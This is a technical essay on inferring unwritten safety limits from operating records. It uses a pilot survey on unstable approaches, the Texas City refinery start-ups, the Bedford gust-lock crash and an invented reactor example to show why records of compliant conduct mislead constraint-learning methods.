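The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed pilots for the Foundation to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. The 2,340 pilots, from around the world, described what they had noticed, felt and discussed during their latest unstable approach. About half had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around within the previous five years. Presage randomly assigned these pilots to recall one kind of event or the other, so that the comparison would not just reflect differences between cautious and bold pilots. The table gives average answers from the two randomly assigned groups.

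| Statement or influence | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (6-point scale) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I agree with my company's policy (6-point scale) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| We made the right decision (6-point scale) | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Influence of the aircraft's instability (4-point scale) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Influence of experience (4-point scale) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
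| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (4-point scale) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (4-point scale) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of fuel levels (4-point scale) | 1.25 | 1.38 |

The pilots who landed mostly did not think they were taking much risk. They said that fuel and schedules had little influence on their decision and that experience had the most. An analyst who modelled the reward as saved time and fuel would predict many of these landings correctly but would largely misidentify the pilots' reasons. However, pilots may be reluctant to admit that a schedule swayed them, and they were recalling events from about three years earlier on average.

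Air traffic control partly shaped some of the crews' conduct. Late clearances or poor directions from controllers occurred in 35% of the landings and 43% of the go-arounds. A learner whose data show only that an aircraft was high and fast near the runway would attribute to the crew alone a decision that a controller had partly made.

#### A better limit than the written one?

The crews may have been following a limit of their own. Of the pilots who recalled a landing, 85% had been flying in good visual conditions, compared with 73% of those who recalled a go-around. The pilots who recalled a landing were also less likely to have encountered wind shear (13% against 20%) or a contaminated runway (6% against 12%). In a separate part of the survey, pilots said where they would go around by their own judgement. They wanted to be on the correct path by roughly 800 feet but thought they could still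 correct excess speed or descent rate at about 500 feet.

Inverse-constraint inference is meant to recover this kind of unwritten standard, which depends on conditions. Such a standard might even improve on the policy. Blajev and Curtis suspect that the existing criteria call for go-arounds on some approaches that carry very little risk, and going around has dangers of its own. Pilots reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits, in one go-around out of ten. But at an airline with nearly perfect compliance, the data would contain no landings from unstable approaches, even harmless ones, so the inferred limit of safe flight would just be the company's rule.

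The pilots' own answers fit this defence less well, because at least some of these landings seem to have been lapses rather than applications of a wiser standard. Pilots who had landed gave an average of 4.15 out of 6 to the statement that they should not have made that decision, while those who had gone around gave 1.43. Only 13% of the pilots describing unstable landings remembered anyone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 56% of those describing go-arounds.

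Yet most of these approaches ended normally. The pilots gave low scores to the statements that they had landed hard (1.55 out of 6) or lost some control on the runway (1.45). A flight recorder logs the touchdown but not whether the pilot regretted the approach, so a lapse and a sound judgement can leave the same data. The survey cannot separate the two either, because Presage did not grade the approaches by how dangerous they were.

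### Why a longer record can make things worse

Under a hard constraint, a single breach reduces the true limit's likelihood to zero, so these landings rule it out no matter how many other crews respected it.

Suppose crews land from an unstable approach on 3.6% of flights. The chance that a record of N flights contains no such landing is 0.964ᴺ, which is 16% for 50 flights, 2.6% for 100 and under 0.1% for 200. Each additional flight therefore makes the method more likely to rule out the right answer, even though more data usually helps an estimate.

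Methods that compare frequencies instead of applying a strict indicator also have little evidence to use. Suppose 3.75% of approaches are unstable, and a controller with no limit would land from all of them. If crews land from 96% of them, landings from unstable approaches make up 3.6% of all approaches. The method has to detect a difference of 0.15 percentage points, which comes entirely from the few crews who went around.

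Although this limit is written down, the available filters would not remove every breach beforehand, because they are looser than the rule. Most policies require a go-around when one or more parameters are out of range. The airlines that spoke to the Foundation had set their monitoring software to report an approach only when two or more were out of range, and the definition in the US Federal Aviation Administration's data-sharing programme requires at least three. Either filter would leave in every landing with a single parameter out of range.

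### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

Some of the most detailed counts of ordinary rule-breaking in the process industries come from the investigation of an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, operators there were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for three hours without drawing any out. The liquid overflowed through the relief system and a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

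The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reviews the computer records of 19 start-ups from April 2000 through the accident. The procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level gauge read 50%, or about 6.5 feet. The gauge covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the 170-foot tower. A separate alarm sounded if the pressure passed 32 psig. The accident start-up exceeded both the gauge's range and the alarm pressure, so each count for the earlier 18 start-ups is one lower than the report's total.

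| What happened during the start-up | All 19 | The earlier 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Level rose above the gauge's range | 15 | 14 |
| Pressure passed the alarm setting | 14 | 13 |
| Both happened | 11 | 10 |
| Neither happened | 1 | 1 |

Nobody at the refinery treated any of the earlier 18 as abnormal or investigated them. Managers had access to the computer records, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they had not known about the deviations.

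The operators overfilled because the level tended to swing during start-up, and if it fell too far, the flow to the furnace could stop. That could damage the furnace tubes or shut the furnace down and delay the start-up. For the same reason, they often controlled the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure called for automatic control. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and was active for slightly more than five hours.

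The CSB concluded that the operators understood the risks of a low liquid level but not those of a high one. It found no sign that their basic training had covered the hazards of a high level in such a tower. They were skilled at avoiding a low level, although a high level was more dangerous.

#### What a learner would have concluded

Suppose an analyst in early 2005 had given a learner the 18 completed start-ups, none of which had ended in an explosion. The learner could not have inferred a hard constraint keeping the level within the gauge's range, because 14 of the start-ups violated it. It also could not have inferred one keeping the pressure below the alarm, because 13 violated that. One start-up stayed within both limits, but it would not have changed either result.

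The learner might also have permitted pressures high enough to open the tower's relief valves. In two start-ups between the beginning of 2003 and the accident, the pressure exceeded the valves' settings and probably sent hydrocarbon vapour to the same drum and vent stack that overflowed in 2005. An analyst who assumed the record was compliant would count these warnings as demonstrations of safe conduct.

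A method that compares frequencies could have found a limit at the bottom of the tower. If the analyst's reward favoured a quick start-up with less liquid to pump in, avoiding low levels would appear to reduce the operators' reward, which would suggest that a limit was constraining them. That limit would be real, since losing the level could damage the furnace. But a controller that obeyed it would keep the tower full, with no inferred upper limit to prevent overfilling. It might also treat the procedure's 50% setting as forbidden, since operators often held the level higher.

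The analyst could not have relied on completed checklists to pick out compliant start-ups, because staff could sign for checks that had not been finished. Before the accident, a supervisor initialled a step to confirm that technicians had checked the alarms and instruments, although he had told them there was no time to finish. A trainee, on a supervisor's instructions, initialled the steps confirming that there were enough staff and that any unsafe conditions had been corrected.

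The CSB examined this unit because it exploded, so its counts do not show how often operators elsewhere depart from procedure. But staff at another refinery also treated past success as permission. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery* reports that the CSB found the refinery had reused an earlier departure from procedure without properly analysing the hazards of the current conditions. The staff inferred from their own history that the departure was acceptable, much as a learner would from operating records.

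### The missing checks at Bedford

*Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 and caught fire. All seven people aboard died. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked so that the wind cannot damage them.

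The pilots would have found the problem within seconds if they had checked the controls before take-off, because the controls would not have moved. AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015) explains that a complete check means moving the controls from stop to stop. The aircraft's quick access recorder showed that the pilots had not made complete checks before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The NTSB called the omission "habitual and not an anomaly".

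The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the pilots' control checks by take-off, counting the crash as number 176. In the 175 earlier take-offs, the pilots made two complete checks and 16 partial ones, and they made no check before the other 157. The checks became rarer over time. Seven of the first ten take-offs had at least a partial check, and both complete checks came within the first 14. Only four of the last 67 take-offs before the crash had any check.

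The correct limit requires pilots to check all the flight controls before take-off. A learner given these 175 take-offs would have ruled it out at the first one, when the pilots moved the elevator and ailerons but not the rudder. It would have had no reason to reconsider, because the aircraft flew successfully after every recorded omission. The check takes a little time and has no visible benefit unless something is wrong, so an automated controller optimized for punctuality and given only the inferred limits would skip it every time.

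Unlike the Texas City operators, these pilots may have known what the check was for. The recorder data cannot show whether they thought it unnecessary, forgot it or had stopped bothering. This makes no difference for the learner, because each explanation leads to the same 157 take-offs without a check.

The data also come from one aircraft, so the 175 take-offs are closer to a single habit than to 175 independent decisions. The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to help examine the wider industry, which led to NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). Comparing operators can show whether a habit is limited to one crew, but a common habit could still be dangerous.

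### Allowing breaches on average

One technical reply is to infer a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost over many runs. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this can allow for noisy sensors and occasional violations by the experts.

Their method takes the reward as known and fixes the permitted average cost, β, in advance. It then alternates between two steps:

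1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within β, and add it to a collection of policies found so far.
2. Adjust the cost function c to make the collected policies as costly as possible, while keeping the experts' average cost within β.

The second step solves

maximise J_mix(c) subject to J_E(c) ≤ β

where J_mix(c) is the average total cost of the collected policies and J_E(c) is that of the experts. To avoid penalising conduct that the learner and the experts share, Gaurav and colleagues give less weight to policies and runs that resemble the demonstrations.

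An idealised version of the method provably ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. The practical version lacks this guarantee, although it still converged in the experiments. However, the method is designed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, which is a poor aim when the expert's habits are the problem.

The start-ups at Texas City show what happens. In the simplest case, the cost function charges c for each start-up in which the level goes above the gauge's range, and nothing for anything else. Operators did this in 14 of the earlier 18 start-ups, or 78%, so the second step requires

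0.78c ≤ β

and raises c until it equals β/0.78. A controller that overfills the tower in a fraction f of its start-ups then has an average cost of fβ/0.78. Keeping this within β means that

f ≤ 0.78

The controller may therefore overfill the tower as often as the operators did. The threshold β has cancelled out, so the analyst cannot make the limit stricter by choosing a smaller one. Gaurav and colleagues note more generally that multiplying the cost function and the threshold by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. Choosing β would matter if costs had an upper bound, but the analyst would then need to know how much overfilling to tolerate, and the record shows only how much the operators tolerated.

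The same calculation would let a controller land from an unstable approach on 3.6% of flights. This is better than ruling out the limit, and it would work well if the recorded breaches were mostly sensor errors. But a controller restricted only on average could use its allowance on the flights where landing earned the most reward. Crews continued more often in good visibility and on clean runways. A controller under schedule pressure might instead continue on a short, wet runway, unless the learned cost function distinguished between these conditions.

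### A separate limit for each group

The other reply is to infer a separate limit for each kind of expert, as the 2023 method by Guanren Qiao and co-workers does. This could help when two groups have legitimately different limits, such as pilots of agile and sluggish aircraft, because one group exceeding the other's limit would no longer rule that limit out. Liu and colleagues classify the method as one for deterministic environments and full coverage, and most operating records meet neither condition.

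Suppose the method had separated the 14 earlier Texas City start-ups that went above the gauge's range from the four that did not. It could then have inferred an upper limit on the liquid level from the four and none from the 14. This would improve on fitting a hard constraint to all 18, which would not have shown that some start-ups stayed lower. But an engineer would still have to choose a limit for the controller, and following the larger group would mean overfilling the tower.

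Choosing the stricter group would have been right in this case, but it is not a reliable rule. Among the airlines, it would select those with nearly perfect compliance, but it would also forbid the low-risk landings that Blajev and Curtis think the policy may wrongly prevent. Across many groups, it would combine all their harmless habits. If one airline avoided a runway because of noise and another avoided steep descents for comfort, a controller that took the strictest limit from each could not use that runway or descend steeply.

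Grouping may also fail when the same people change gradually. The Bedford pilots' checks became rarer over many flights, so a method would have to decide where to divide those flights. Even a perfect division would leave two complete checks in one group and 157 omissions in another, and the flight data would not show that the smaller group was right.

Both methods have this difficulty because they use only experts' actions and the resulting rewards. If operators overfill a tower on 78% of start-ups, the data look the same whether the fill limit is too strict or overfilling is dangerous but has not yet caused an explosion.

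The absence of an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each overfilled start-up had carried an independent 19% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 5% chance that 14 in a row would be safe. The same calculation for the 173 Bedford take-offs without a complete check gives a risk of 1.7% per take-off, which no airline would accept. Airlines have far more landings from unstable approaches to count, so they can set a much lower upper limit on the average risk. But that average includes both slightly fast approaches to long, dry runways and high, fast approaches to wet runways with a tailwind, and the second kind could be far more dangerous than average.

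## Adding evidence that compliant records lack

More records of the same conduct rarely show why crews avoid something. New evidence helps when it would differ depending on whether the cause is a real limit or something else, such as a habit, a hidden cost or a gap in the record. The synthetic counterfactuals of Zhang and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because they come from the same record and the same assumed reward. An analyst needs records from crews with other goals, runs staged to test the explanations, people's judgements of past runs, or an engineering study of what would go wrong if crews did what they now avoid.

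### Crews with different goals

Records from periods when crews had different goals can test different parts of the boundary. Suppose a shortage triples the price of the invented reactor's output. After subtracting wear on the seals, the five settings from 300 to 340 °C now earn 0, 3, 6, 5 and 4. If crews care about the price and avoid high temperatures only to protect the seals, the maximum entropy model predicts that 32% of shifts will run above 320. The chance that none of 20 shifts does so is then 0.04%, compared with about 50% at the ordinary price. Crews who still stop at 320 during the shortage therefore probably have another reason for stopping there. When the owner wants low output, crews might run at 300, which would show that they do not regard that setting as forbidden.

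Kim and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. Each task has its own known reward, and one constraint applies to all of them. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy for each task under the current constraint. Then, from the constraints that every expert satisfied, it picks the one that best separates the policies' pooled runs from the experts' pooled runs. If a corridor seems forbidden in one task but an expert on another task uses it, the algorithm has to permit it.

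Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach different goals in a maze with hidden walls. With data from only one task, the algorithm inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It approximately recovered the real walls when given data from all ten. They also tried inferring a separate constraint from each task and combining the ten, either by averaging or by taking the strictest result. Neither worked, which is unsurprising because nine of the ten constraints could forbid a corridor that only one expert needed.

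A real plant might need far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks requires a number of tasks that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the acceptable error. Ignoring a constant factor, it takes about 1,000 tasks to choose among 1,000 candidates with 95% confidence and an error within a tenth of the largest possible. The maze result suggests that this estimate is too high.

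Plant archives may already include periods when crews pursued different goals, such as running at full output, following daily demand or warming up after a shutdown. Using these records requires little beyond finding out what crews were trying to achieve in each period. However, the same limit must apply to every task, and it may not, since a temperature that is safe at steady power may be unsafe during warm-up. The crews must also have been free to adjust the temperature to suit each goal, rather than required by a manual to keep it fixed.

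When nobody recorded the goals, the analyst can try to infer them too. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort unlabelled runs into groups, estimate a reward for each group, and look for bans that improve the fit across all groups together. In their small grid test, some experts preferred grass and others preferred rock, but none could enter water. On average over 50 sets of demonstrations, 13% of the cells the method banned were safe, and it missed 4.5% of the forbidden cells. With a single goal assumed for all experts, the figures were 14% and 6.5%, so sorting the runs added little here. The method still banned safe cells that neither kind of expert had visited.

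### Choosing the next demonstration

The confidence-aware method can show an analyst that a record is too short, but not which new runs would help most. Active learning addresses this by choosing the conditions for the next demonstration. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, present a version called GP-ACL. It represents the unknown limit with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The method works as follows:

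1. Find the moments in existing demonstrations when the expert was right at the unknown limit. These are the moments when the known costs and limits cannot explain the expert's path under the KKT conditions.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to those points and to the estimated direction of the boundary there, then draw several plausible versions of the limit from it.
3. For each version, find the point on its boundary where the model is most uncertain.
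4. Choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest permitted route should press against the true boundary nearby.
5. Ask the expert for a demonstration between them, add it to the data and repeat.

For step 4, the method generates two start-goal pairs, because the best placement depends on whether the forbidden region bulges outwards or curves inwards at that point.

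Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped region, GP-ACL correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, against 94.2% for random choice, which is about one-seventh as many errors. With a simpler vehicle, the gain was under one percentage point for three of four regions. They also tried the method on a real robot arm but did not report an accuracy figure, because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. In the simulations, the expert was an optimisation program that was given the forbidden region and minimised only path length, so every detour was informative, whereas a pilot's detour might have other causes.

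Such demonstrations are harmless in a simulation, but an airline could not stage them with passengers aboard, because the method involves deliberately searching for conditions near a boundary that nobody has located. Qiu and colleagues required most starts and goals to have at least a 55% estimated probability of being safe, but accepted 30% for some starts.

Airline crews train regularly in simulators, and an instructor could add a few chosen approaches to a session, though this would take some simulator time. A flight simulator is most reliable in conditions for which engineers have flight-test data, and an unknown limit may lie outside those conditions. Crews also know that a simulated crash will not hurt them. Simulators are therefore more useful for revealing habits than for locating physical dangers. If pilots readily fly a steeper approach once the instructor gives them a reason to,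 they were probably not treating it as unsafe.

Plant engineers have a little more freedom to experiment. They can raise a temperature by a degree or two under supervision, with the automatic trips active, and watch how the plant responds. For American power reactors, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the tests a licensee may run without the NRC's prior approval. Neither option suits methods that let the learner explore for itself, such as the strategies Yue and colleagues propose, unless it explores in a simulator.

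A less demanding way to use a simulator is to let an automated controller operate under the inferred limits and ask experienced operators to interrupt it when they object. Liu and colleagues mention learning from such interventions as a way to avoid having people demonstrate everything themselves. After each interruption, the analyst can ask the operator about that particular moment.

### Rankings, exceedances and near misses

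People can also judge runs that have already happened. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use runs that someone has sorted into ordered groups, such as good, bad and very bad. If run i is in a better group than run j, the model gives that ordering the probability

P(i above j) = exp(βRᵢ − m) / [exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ)]

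R is a run's average reward per step, including unknown penalties for breaking limits, and β measures how closely the rankings follow reward. The margin m forces a wider gap between groups, so very bad runs receive a heavier penalty than slightly bad ones. The program searches for the limits and penalties that make the rankings most probable. Sorting runs into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 comparisons, which is faster than ranking every pair individually.

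In one test, a simulated robot lost reward whenever it passed position 8. Papadimitriou and Brown's method located this limit with a typical error of about 0.3. The soft-constraint method of Gaurav and co-authors had a typical error of 8.4, because it placed the limit near the robot's starting position and so forbade almost everything. But Papadimitriou and Brown gave their own method 100 runs labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while they gave the other method 200 runs labelled good, some of which broke the limit. The difference in error is therefore better evidence that labelled bad runs help than that one algorithm is better. Programs generated the runs, so the test did not show what happens when reviewers disagree.

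A record of only compliant conduct has no bad group. Exceedances and near misses could supply one, but they are weak examples of unsafe conduct. Exceedances concern only thresholds the airline has already set. A near miss can point to an unknown limit because somebody judged that the flight or shift almost went wrong, but that judgement usually covers the whole event, most of which may have been safe.

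Two methods try to identify which part of a run was unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives each state the label of its whole run and treats these labels as noisy. It therefore assigns little blame to states that appear in both safe and unsafe runs, such as taxiing to the runway. *TraCeS* (2025) gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values to estimate the probability that the run has not yet broken the limit. If three stages of an approach have values of 0.99, 0.10 and 0.98, the approach has about a 10% chance of having complied, almost entirely because of the second stage. The tests of TraCeS used simulated control tasks in which a known cost determined the labels, so the labels were more consistent than real reports would be.

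Reports are also incomplete, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose crews report 30% of flights that cross a dangerous boundary and 1% of all other flights. If we suspect that flying above a certain speed crosses such a boundary, one reported flight above that speed multiplies the odds that it does by 30. An unreported flight above that speed multiplies the odds by only 0.71, so it takes about ten unreported flights to cancel one report. This calculation fails if crews do not recognise the danger, as at Texas City. Engineers who understand the hazard should therefore help sort the runs, even though their time costs more than counting reports.

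### Asking why crews hold back

None of this evidence directly gives the reason for a limit, but design documents sometimes do. They may include the temperature at which a material weakens or the response time that a calculation assumes, and looking these up usually takes less work than collecting new runs. However, design documents describe the plant as its designers intended it, and later modifications may have made those details out of date.

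A hazard analysis starts from the physical system instead of from conduct. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the plant section by section and considers deviations such as "more temperature" or "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent harm. This can confirm a danger that no crew has ever approached, even one that the reward gives crews no reason to approach. It can also show that conduct crews avoid only by convention is safe. The study takes days or weeks of several specialists' time, and the team can still miss a hazard that none of its members can imagine.

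Incident reports help check the analysis because they record what happened when a plant left its usual range. But they are a biased sample, because they describe the conditions before an accident and not the many occasions when the same conditions did no harm. The analyst has to look for those occasions in the operating record.

Interviews are often the quickest way to find a missing part of the reward. An analyst could show operators a case in which hotter running would have made more money and ask what stopped them. Useful follow-up questions change one motive at a time, such as whether they would run at 330 °C if new seals were free, or if a manager approved it in writing. An operator who says yes to both is probably not avoiding a danger they know about. The analyst should also ask where each operator learned the practice, in case they all copied one instructor.

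People asked why they do something may not know, or may give a respectable reason for a shortcut. Their answers are most useful when the analyst can check them. For example, the analyst can check "it damages the seals" against maintenance bills and test "the temperature gets away from you" in a simulator.

### What regulators expect of the data

Aviation and nuclear regulators have begun to address machine-learned functions, but much of what they have published is guidance or a proposal.

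Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires the data used for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The article does not apply directly to aircraft, but the Act requires later EU aviation rules to take such requirements into account. In response, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Inverse-constraint inference does not fit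 neatly into either category of learning, since many versions train a policy by reinforcement learning.

Under EASA guidance on data-driven AI, data are complete if they sufficiently cover a function's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. They are representative if their distribution resembles that of the inputs the function will receive in service. A record of only compliant conduct can meet both criteria and still be inadequate for finding a limit. For example, 100,000 ordinary landings might cover every airport and season in the right proportions without including one landing beyond the suspected boundary. An analyst would need to show separately that crews had both the opportunity and a reason to cross that boundary.

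The Act also requires developers to examine data for bias. An EASA presentation on its proposal quotes the Act's particular emphasis on data outputs that "influence inputs for future operations". Inferred limits create this problem because once a controller obeys a ceiling of 320 °C, every new shift it runs will stay below 320. An analyst who adds those shifts to the record will become more confident in the ceiling without learning anything about the danger. The archive should therefore mark which runs came from a controller already following the inferred limit.

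In the United States, the binding aircraft rules concern the finished system more than its training data. For large airliners, federal regulation 14 CFR § 25.1309 requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, however engineers built the system. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans but is not binding.

For American reactors, Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 requires licensees to control and verify the design of safety-related equipment. Section 50.36 also requires technical specifications to derive from the plant's safety analysis, so a ceiling inferred from operators' conduct alone could not become a technical specification. In 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts jointly published advisory considerations for using AI in nuclear applications.

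### Testing the 330 °C ceiling

The likelihood search inferred that 330 and 340 °C were banned at the invented reactor, so the inferred limit forbids running at 330 °C or above. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to give this limit to an automated controller.

She first considers other explanations. According to the maintenance manual, seals wear faster above 320, and including wear in the model lowers the probability that 330 is forbidden from over 99.9% to 18%. But the archive also includes 20 shifts during a shortage, when output sold for triple the usual price, and none of them ran above 320. That would be very unlikely if wear were the only reason to avoid higher settings.

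The interviews weaken this evidence. Operators say a former shift manager told everyone to stay at or below 320, so the 20 shifts may reflect one person's decision. She needs to know why he made it. If he was only protecting the seals, and a hazard analysis found no danger at 340, she would reject the ceiling as a safety limit and include wear in the controller's reward instead. If nobody could find a reason, she would keep the ceiling for now, because the lost output is minor compared with a damaged reactor.

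The reason is in an old incident report. A cooling pump failed while the reactor was running at 320 °C, and the temperature reached 338 before the operators cut power. According to the hazard analysis, damage begins at 350, and after a pump failure the temperature climbs by 4 °C a minute until someone cuts power. The written limit of 340 is based on operators cutting power within one minute, by which time a reactor running at the limit would reach 344. In the incident, they took four and a half minutes. When she stages the same failure in a simulator, the slowest crew takes five.

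A five-minute delay adds 20 °C, so a reactor running at 330 °C would reach 350 °C just as the slowest crew responded. With a margin of 5 °C, the highest acceptable temperature is 325 °C. The crews were right to avoid 330 °C, but nobody could have inferred the 325 °C limit from their record.

The result of Qadri and colleagues matters here because this limit depends heavily on human reaction time. If an automatic system cut power within 30 seconds, the temperature would rise only 2 °C, and the same calculation would permit 343 °C, which is above the written limit of 340 °C. However, the controller that runs the plant might fail at the same time as the pump, leaving the operators to respond. The engineer therefore revises the ceiling to 325 °C until the plant has a separate, tested trip for pump failures. She also reports that the written limit is too high while the plant relies on people to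 cut the power.
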